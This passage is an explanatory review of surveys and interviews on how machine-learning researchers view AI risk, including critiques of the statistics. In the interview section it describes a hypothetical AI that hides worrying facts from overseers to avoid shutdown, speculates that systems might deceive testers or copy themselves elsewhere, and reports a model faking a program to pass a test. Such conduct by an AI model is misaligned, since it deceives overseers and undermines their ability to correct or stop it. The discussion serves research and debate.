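Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had a paper at NeurIPS. Around a hundred were doctoral students, about 20 were LinkedIn contacts, and most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was doing the project. Academics were the most experienced group, with a median of about five years in machine learning. The results therefore describe working researchers, many of them early in their careers, and probably very few technical leaders.

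Only one person in ten replied, so the sample probably leans towards people already curious about AI safety, and respondents may know the subject better than conference authors in general.

Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The ideas were the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. The last is the proposal that AI systems should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to think about it.

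| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field published the figures in the two outer columns, and the middle column is the remainder. Among academics alone, the share unfamiliar with instrumental convergence rises to 70%. The basic problem is therefore fairly well known, but the reasons for thinking it dangerous and the proposed ways of handling it are not. For comparison, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a review of several older data sets, reports that 39% of Gates's interviewees in 2022 had heard of AI alignment.

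These percentages look less alarming beside those for the four machine-learning concepts on the same questionnaire. Everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms, but 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours. And 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Most of that 43% must do something very like this whenever they train a model.

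The same could be true of the safety terms. Field measured whether people knew an argument's name, but someone can work out that a robot needs to stay switched on to fetch the coffee without knowing what that argument is called. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Even if everyone in that 37% agreed, roughly one respondent in seven accepted something close to the conclusion without knowing the term.

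The statement is only close to the conclusion of the instrumental convergence argument, though. It says that such drives will "spontaneously emerge", which might appeal to someone who imagines a machine developing an animal instinct. Instrumental convergence requires only a goal and the ability to plan, not an instinct. A survey that described each argument in two plain sentences and asked "Have you come across this before?" would measure awareness better than a list of terms.

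### A mistaken 21%

At least 37% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, although the survey's abstract says only 21% had. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The true figure is probably higher than 37%, because the other 63% includes everyone who chose "heard of it". The published table merges them with the people who had never heard of it, so readers cannot work out how many were new to the term.

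Field repeats the slip in the discussion, which gives 21% as the share who "had heard of, or were familiar with" the idea. The error matters because the claim that "four in five AI experts have never heard of the main argument" is likely to be repeated, and the data don't support it. Even the corrected figure counts against the assumption that AI experts have weighed this argument and rejected it, since most respondents had at best heard the name.

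### Tools and agents

Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements based on objections that researchers raised in Gates's interviews. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, is that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

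Safety researchers leaned furthest towards the agent view. The figures below are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
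| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professions differ least on self-preservation, the statement nearest to instrumental convergence. They differ much more on whether the off switch will work and on whether present methods lead to AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research. An academic could accept that a sufficiently advanced system would resist being turned off, yet remain calm because they think nobody knows how to build one. Explaining instrumental convergence to that person again would not address their reason for being calm.

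Field describes the two views as distinct worldviews, but the analysis grouped statements, not people. If respondents had split into two equal camps at the ends of the five-point scale, the standard deviation of their answers would be about 2. An even spread over the five options would give 1.4. The actual values lie between 1.03 and 1.32, which looks more like a continuum with many people near the middle. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think it deserves attention.

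The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. This group made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of 111 people, but the actual number may be lower. The published share of academics, 66.3%, doesn't match any whole number of people out of 111. All the published shares do fit a total of 86, which is close to the 87 people who reached the last part of the survey and would mean eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry. The safety researchers' averages are also all multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), which suggests that they come from seven people. If so, one person changing an answer from "agree" to "neutral" would move the group's average by 0.14.

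### Does unfamiliarity make people less worried?

Field concludes from this that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, and that better communication would reduce it. The main evidence is that the better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (*r* = −0.23).

A correlation of this kind runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship, and its square gives the share of the variation in one answer that is associated with variation in the other. Here the square is 0.053, so about 5% of the variation in answers to the question about risk is associated with familiarity. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is only around a hundred people, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to just below zero.

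The safety researchers could account for most of even this small correlation. They know the terms because they work on them, and they are worried, which is often why they took up the work. Suppose that there were eight of them among 86 respondents, and that they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 4. They scored about 1.7 points lower on "overstated". Now suppose that familiarity had no connection at all with worry inside either group. With standard deviations of about 1.3 for familiarity, which is a guess that fits the published percentages, and 1.19 for the statement, the correlation across the whole sample would be

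*r* ≈ −(0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19.

That would produce most of the −0.23 correlation even if no academic or engineer had become more worried by learning anything. A correlation computed without the safety researchers would be far more informative.

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41% of the others. But the first group was only about 20 people (23% of the sample), so 15% of it is three people. If all eight safety researchers were in that group and none of them agreed, the rate among the other dozen or so would be 25%. That is still below 41%, but the evidence is too weak to base an outreach programme on.

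The direction of causation is also uncertain. A researcher who watches a coding agent delete a colleague's files may start to worry, read about other people's concerns, and only then learn the phrase "instrumental convergence". The survey would record someone who was both familiar and concerned, though the concern came first. Interest in philosophy, choice of friends, or a wish to see AGI built soon could also affect both familiarity and concern. Field found that people who wanted AGI soon were more confident about the off switch, averaging 3.4, than people who wanted it never to be built, who averaged 1.8.

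A sceptic could also apply the same reasoning to the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about the machine-learning concepts, and say that their concern might come from unfamiliarity with engineering. Field explains the difference by saying that these respondents are thinking about future systems rather than current ones. That is plausible but unproven, and sceptics can say just as plausibly that they haven't read the alignment literature because they looked at its premises and decided the rest was not worth their time.

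Some of the written comments read like considered disagreement. One respondent said that language models have broad understanding but no "intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the danger was slow harm to society, such as false news weakening a shared view of the world, rather than a rogue machine. It is not clear that knowing more terms would change either respondent's mind. The better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their views change. When Field had participants read a short passage, their views shifted little if at all.

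### What the larger surveys add

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled conference authors four times. It has kept its questions nearly the same (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the surveys are useful for tracking change. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence", and how likely a disastrous outcome is.

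| Year of poll | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 question on risk was worded slightly differently. It was about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as an example, whereas the later figures are for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

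AI Impacts conducted its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio described the results in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On average, researchers put the risk at 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% put it at one in ten or more, and 26% put it at one in four or more.

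The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change. People asked for a small probability tend to pick a round number, so when opinion drifts upwards the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. The average rose by only about two points, from 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives that earlier average and reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. This range is more informative than a single figure because it shows how widely AI researchers disagree.

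These numbers don't show whether the respondents had met the arguments. The closest measure is a question about how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that, in the 2022 answers, people who had thought more about the subject were more concerned and more in favour of safety research. As with Field's correlation, the causation could run in either direction.

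In 2023, researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the risk of an AI catastrophe gave it a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer complaints about the surveys, reports that those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These answers count against the idea that researchers are relaxed because they haven't heard the case. Perhaps those who had thought little about the risk produced their number on the spot and soon forgot it. In that case they lacked a reason to act on the number, which a new argument might or might not supply.

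Researchers' support for safety research is also older and more widespread than their knowledge of the arguments for it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 responded, and 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority than it did. Portfolio gives a comparable figure of 72% from the 2024 AI Impacts survey.

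"Safety" had a broad meaning in 2019, however, and the issues respondents rated most important included the safety of self-driving cars, bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems. Respondents gave less weight than the American public did to value alignment, which Zhang and colleagues defined as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". A respondent could therefore call for more safety research while thinking only of the safety of self-driving cars.

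### The dispute over bias

The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, and some researchers objected to how AI Impacts had obtained it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints. AI Impacts had taken money from funders tied to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics suspected that this funding had shaped the questions.

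Tom Dietterich, who had signed the mild 2015 letter as AAAI's president, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view, and he disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

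Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply.

Grace's reply in the FAQ deals mostly with who answered. The 2023 invitation went to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and offered payment; 15% responded. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left because extinction came up. Grace calculates that even if the least worried 5% had all dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the question, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

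The larger worry is that 85% of those invited never replied, so people alarmed about AI risk may have been more likely to take part. If they had pushed up the median, it should have fallen when AI Impacts left out everyone with more than a slight interest in the subject, because people who had hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to have joined in order to promote it. The median did not fall, which is convincing evidence against the charge that alarmed people swamped the sample.

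It doesn't answer Dietterich, who objected to the questions. Wording clearly matters in these polls. When AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every *task*, the date by which they gave even odds moved from 2042 to 2098. AI Impacts also discusses a 2023 experiment in which other researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result and that nobody has shown the smaller numbers to be more accurate. Both points are fair, but if a change of format can have an effect anywhere near that large, it is safer to read 5% or 10% as "not negligible" than as a probability.

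Mitchell's guess about busy people matters more when studying technical leaders. She and Dietterich are both senior, and neither is in the data. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier laboratories, because those laboratories now publish less at the conferences where it finds its names. The surveys may therefore represent conference authors fairly but provide little information about the people who direct them.

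*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) seems to contradict the rival survey, but it asked a different question. It surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, more than three-quarters of them in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues had objected to treating researchers as forecasters, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use (11%), followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and job losses.

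The two teams have since criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues, who sent 99,516 invitations, report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, because the first counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and the second counts only the 4,260 responses that were analysed.

The findings can be reconciled, though the authors disagree. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe some day may still name fake videos as the main worry because they see such videos every day. The AI Impacts respondents ranked the dangers in a similar order, with 83% seeing substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI spreading false information and 46% in a powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3% figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, since they put worries about alignment and control in a separate category,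 which held another 4%. Their survey shows that very few researchers put extinction first when answering in their own words, but it does not support the stronger claim that the other 97% think the risk is zero.

### Expectations since 2025

In Field's results, safety researchers and academics disagreed about how near AGI is at least as sharply as they disagreed about what goals it would have. Someone who knows every argument in the literature can still think AGI won't arrive until next century. Surveys of what researchers expect may therefore explain more of the disagreement than surveys of which terms they know. Several surveys of expectations have been done in the past year.

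The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares predictions from different groups, polled experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in April and May 2026. It asked them to predict the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. When the poll opened, the best models could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that all three groups expected this to rise to between three and four hours by the end of the year. They disagreed about tasks of eight hours or more, which the median superforecaster expected by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037.

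The leaders of the laboratories expect far faster progress than any of these groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 paper on the institute's expert panel, finds that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Disagreement among the experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

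Experts are also more hopeful about AI than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues note in their review of earlier polls that both groups wanted more regulation. An expert can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still want oversight, so this optimism is poor evidence that experts have dismissed the risks.

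Survey questions about catastrophe have become harder to compare because the word now covers very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts usually see the group's answers before they answer again. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The study's examples of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without any machine pursuing a goal of its own. This makes the estimates hard to compare with the AI Impacts figures, which sound much less gloomy.

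In the most recent poll, the technology news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Jacob Coxon had recently resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, so some of the answers may reflect that month's news. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Close to 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. Yet when choosing the main danger of the next ten years, 38% chose malicious use by people, 28% chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power, and fewer chose misaligned goals.

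Many of the respondents worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a system capable of this would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. About a quarter thought such systems already existed.

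Respondents agreed much less about AGI, even though Cybernews defined it for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of those surveyed, 22% said AGI was already here, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. A researcher who tells a pollster they are worried about AGI may therefore mean a system already in use or one that nobody yet knows how to build.

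## Interviews: how researchers respond when they hear the arguments

An interviewer can go beyond a survey question about whether someone knows the term "instrumental convergence" by explaining the idea and hearing the person's response. In the largest set of such interviews, Vael Gates, who later founded the outreach organisation Arkose, spoke to 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. ChatGPT was released that November, so the researchers were responding before chatbots had made AI risk a common topic.

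### Who took part and what they heard

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came through recommendations and were generally more senior. The invitation offered payment for a conversation about AI and the future of the field. It gave the benefits and risks of AI as a sample topic, but Gates left out AI safety and advanced AI to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of those invited replied. The neutral wording removed one selection effect, but the people who agreed were probably friendlier than average or more interested in the payment.

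Few of the 97 researchers interviewed were technical leaders. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, the largest group, and only three were full professors. The median age was 30, and 57 worked in the United States.

Gates first asked about general hopes and worries, then about when, if ever, AI would be able to do any human job, including a chief executive's. Gates next described an imaginary "CEO AI" told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates explained that nobody knows how to express these goals mathematically, and asked about the argument that "highly intelligent systems" would "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

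In the last part of the story, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, which they give based on a one-page memo, so it leaves anything that might worry them out of the memo. Gates then asked about the argument that such systems would have "an incentive to behave in ways to ensure that they are not shut off", and that this would again be dangerous.

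The interviews were conversations in which Gates often argued back. Because Gates took the risk seriously and did every interview, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the person making them. Gates thought that being friendly and having a Stanford post had helped. The questions also varied, because Gates skipped some when time ran short or when the interviewee seemed frustrated or unlikely to care. One assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked the sorting.

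### Agreement at first hearing

Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. (The 39% figure in the previous section comes from an earlier count of 86 interviews.) Not everyone who knew the term "alignment" could have defined it.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 did both. Some of this overlap comes from people thinking aloud about a new idea. But the published comparisons count anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing, which makes the arguments look somewhat more convincing than they were.

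The counts also differ from the interviewer's own impression. In June 2022 Gates told an audience at Stanford that researchers had been much less willing to accept the shutdown argument than the earlier ones, but in the full data 60% accepted it at some point, compared with 58% for alignment. Gates also put the questions to the audience, and nearly everyone who typed a reply agreed with both arguments. This illustrates a selection effect, since the audience had chosen to spend an hour on the subject.

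Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Roughly 53% of these newcomers to the topic accepted the argument, compared with 64% of those who already knew the term. Field's survey suggested that scepticism comes largely from not knowing the literature. These figures only modestly support that idea, because about half the newcomers accepted a simple version of the argument within minutes, and about a third of the people who knew the term did not accept it.

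*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) offers weak evidence that eminent researchers were easier to convince. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. However, one version of the analysis tested about 370 pairings of a researcher's background with an answer. About 18 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, and 17 did. The link with university rank had the smallest *p*-value, 0.002, but the smallest of 370 would often be about that low by chance.

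### When AGI seemed impossible

Some interviewees lost interest before Gates reached either argument. Twenty-one people maintained throughout the interview that AI able to do any human job would never exist. Among the 73 who expected it, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said longer, and 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer.

Researchers who didn't believe AGI would arrive most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Others thought that no machine could replicate creativity or something else about human biology, that an AI would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain. Gates answered that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

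Disbelief in highly intelligent systems kept the conversation from going further, because both arguments are about what such systems would do. Someone who thinks these systems are impossible can accept the logic and still have no reason to care about their off switches. Gates concluded that expecting AGI was "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The correlation between expecting AGI and accepting the alignment argument was only 0.28. None of the 21 disbelievers expressed interest in alignment research, but only about five of them answered a question about it, because Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the premise.

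Another nine people said at one point that AGI would never happen but also gave a date for it. They may have been changing their minds, since the date came later in the conversation in all four of the transcripts that were checked. But four of the nine put AGI more than 200 years away, which gives them little reason to change their research plans.

### The objections and the replies

Many interviewees expected ordinary development, in which engineers find faults and fix them, to solve the alignment problem. Gates replied that the companies building AI may have no strong financial reason to make it fit human values, so AI could get better without becoming better aligned. A later essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues on more technical grounds that engineers cannot fix faults they can't recognise, so ordinary development stops working once AI's work is too complex for people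 to judge.

Optimists now have a better version of this objection. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes giving the remaining research to trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability. Ten thousand of them working at ten times human speed would do as much work in a year as one researcher would in 100,000 years. Each generation of AI could also help align a slightly more capable successor. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects the idea that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem.

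Errors can build up over a chain of successors. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the intended goals, and nobody notices a failure, all ten of ten handovers will preserve them only about 60% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure. Checks between generations would improve the odds, but only if people or earlier AIs can still tell a good successor from a bad one.

Others trusted **testing**, or oversight by a human or a second AI. Gates replied that a system good enough at reasoning might realise that people intended to stop it, and then deceive them or copy itself elsewhere. This was speculation in 2022, and Gates admitted that the systems of the day did nothing of the kind. It is less speculative now that GPT-5 mini has built a fake program to satisfy a test, as described earlier, although people caught it doing so, which supports the case for testing.

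People who rejected the shutdown argument most often thought the objective would be designed well enough that the AI would have no incentive to avoid being switched off. A few suggested not telling the AI that anyone could switch it off, but Gates thought an AI capable of operating in the real world would discover off switches for itself. The boat-racing example is a good answer to the objection about design, since nobody designed the boat to go round in circles. Designers can try to build a more cautious agent, such as the robot that is unsure what its human wants, but they have then accepted the argument's point that the incentive is something to design against.

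Several interviewees pointed out that people are misaligned too, and the world copes. Gates gave three reasons why AI might be worse: most people have far less power than a very capable AI would have, people resemble one another more than they would resemble an AI, and people have the chance to align AI because they are building it. The last reason doesn't help Gates's case, because if designers can choose a machine's values, it might turn out better than a colleague, whose values nobody can choose.

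Some interviewees also argued that alignment need not be perfect. This is one of the best objections, because Gates repeatedly asked, when presenting the argument, what would happen if an AI was not "perfectly aligned". *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* sets a more modest target, "robust reasonable compliance", and claims that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. A defender of the original argument would have to show that small alignment errors become disastrous as an AI's power grows, which is much harder than showing that such errors will occur.

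Many researchers assumed that **others were dealing with the problem**: the leading companies, governments or society. Gates answered that far more people were working to make AI more capable than to make it safe, and that the safety field was growing more slowly. This is the easiest objection to settle with facts, because it is about who is working on what today. Some researchers thought that people would stop developing AGI if it began to look dangerous. Gates doubted that humans were good at stopping anything with so much money and power behind it.

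Seventeen people said that misuse mattered more than an AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous than AGI. Some of them mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interview period. These researchers were mostly making a point about priorities, and they could accept the whole argument and still worry more about something else. The usual reply is that misuse and misalignment are separate problems, and that misuse does nothing to make misalignment less likely. That is true, but it doesn't address their priorities. The later surveys in which malicious use ranked first suggest that many researchers still have similar priorities.

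### What stayed with them

Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 of them (41%) said yes. Gates acknowledges that this share is too high. Gates added the question partway through the study and tended not to ask it of people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked changed their mind, the true share would be 25%. A yes could also reflect a small change, such as a new guess about when AGI will arrive.

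In late July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants. The email first asked for permission to share their transcripts, which the other 11 had already given. Eighty-two people replied, an unusually high rate for a study of this kind. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

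People could report a lasting effect without having been persuaded. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported one, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Seven of the 19 people who had told Gates that they hadn't changed their mind also reported a lasting effect. Someone who left the call more certain that the worry was silly could truthfully have answered yes. The same friendly interviewer asked the question, which may have made it harder to say no.

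The 15% is closer to the goal of outreach, but Gates did not ask what the 12 people had done, so their actions could range from reading a paper to starting a research programme. The study also had no comparison group to show how many would have done the same without the interview.

None of the 12 people who reported a new action had shown interest in alignment research when they spoke to Gates. Thirteen others had, and 11 of them answered the follow-up. This could be chance, because at the overall rate of 15%, a group of 11 would include nobody who had acted about one time in six. The result is still a reason not to treat polite interest at the end of a call as a commitment.

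Accepting the argument also had no visible connection with willingness to work on alignment. Fifty people responded to both the alignment argument and a question about doing alignment research. Of those who had accepted the argument, 68% said no to the research, compared with 69% of those who had not. Their reasons were mostly practical. People had other skills and interests, felt too far from the relevant research, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

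Interested researchers wanted to learn more and to have a specific question to work on or some incentive to do the work. Gates concluded that anyone presenting the arguments should suggest concrete projects related to the researcher's existing work. The 28 researchers who rated introductory readings for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* likewise preferred technical material to philosophy.

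### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Gates's list of objections doesn't show which ones separate people who worry from people who don't. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out in a much larger study, *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025 and revised the following September), using podcast interviews instead of a sample of researchers. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The guests include technical leaders whom surveys seldom reach, such as Yann LeCun and Sam Altman.

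Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value or a definition. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

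| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests talked mostly about current facts but disagreed mostly about cause and effect and what will happen next. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

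Across the debate, optimists tended to see AI as something its makers design, while pessimists tended to see it as something whose abilities emerge in ways nobody planned. Gates encountered much the same division when researchers said that nobody would design the objective that way. If Koçak and colleagues are right, moral appeals are unlikely to persuade many sceptics, because they already agree that extinction would be terrible. Evidence about how AI systems behave should be more persuasive, though no evidence available today can settle a forecast.

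These results warrant caution, partly because a podcast host chose the speakers and some of them are not AI researchers. About three-quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models inferred. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the extraction was generally sound. But speakers left their values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the models had to infer values most often.

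### Interviews after three years of rapid progress

In 2022 Gates had some sympathy for researchers who thought it was too early to worry. People in the 1950s could have done little about AI safety because they knew nothing of deep learning, and if AGI were 300 years away it would make sense to wait. Events since then have weakened this objection more than any other. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, conference authors predicted that machines able to do every task would arrive nearly two decades earlier than they had predicted in 2022.

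The 2025 interviews that Field and colleagues published in March 2026 were about the more specific question of what would happen if AI took over AI research. Besides the seven laboratory employees, the participants were four people who had left a frontier laboratory, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits. The team found participants through contacts and through published papers and conference workshops on related subjects. One author, working alone, identified the themes in the transcripts, and the language model Claude sorted participants into the categories used in the charts.

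Only two of Field and colleagues' participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, whereas over a fifth of Gates's interviewees had ruled out AGI altogether. This comparison exaggerates the change in researchers' views, because Gates tried to reach typical conference authors, while Field and colleagues sought people who knew the subject.

Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed raised technical doubts about explosive growth, yet 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks, so at least 11 did both. These views are compatible because two common fears do not depend on explosive growth. In 18 interviews people worried that faster research would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 they worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind.

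Most of the laboratory researchers saw a clear path to automated research, while more of the academics expected major obstacles. Eleven people mentioned a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and most of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance.

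The participants also named evidence that would change their minds. A professsaid it would be a milestone if an AI could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and a laboratory researcher was waiting for systems that could finish a 40-hour task. In 2022, some researchers had asked for examples of the problem in current systems, and Gates had few to give. By the time of these interviews, both sides could name results to watch for. But Field and colleagues spoke to each person only once, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind when AI passed one of these tests.

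The study's abstract overstates how many people expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. It gives the number as 17 of 25, but in the results only 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

Field and colleagues also report a regional divide, which they call speculative. A professor at a Chinese university said that people on the social network Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Several Europeans, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar scepticism, and one doctoral student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". These are a few people's impressions of what others around them think,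 and are weak evidence of what Chinese or European technical leaders believe. The professor was not sceptical, and expected companies to remove people from AI research as soon as humans became the bottleneck.

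## Experiments: what readings, talks and long debates change

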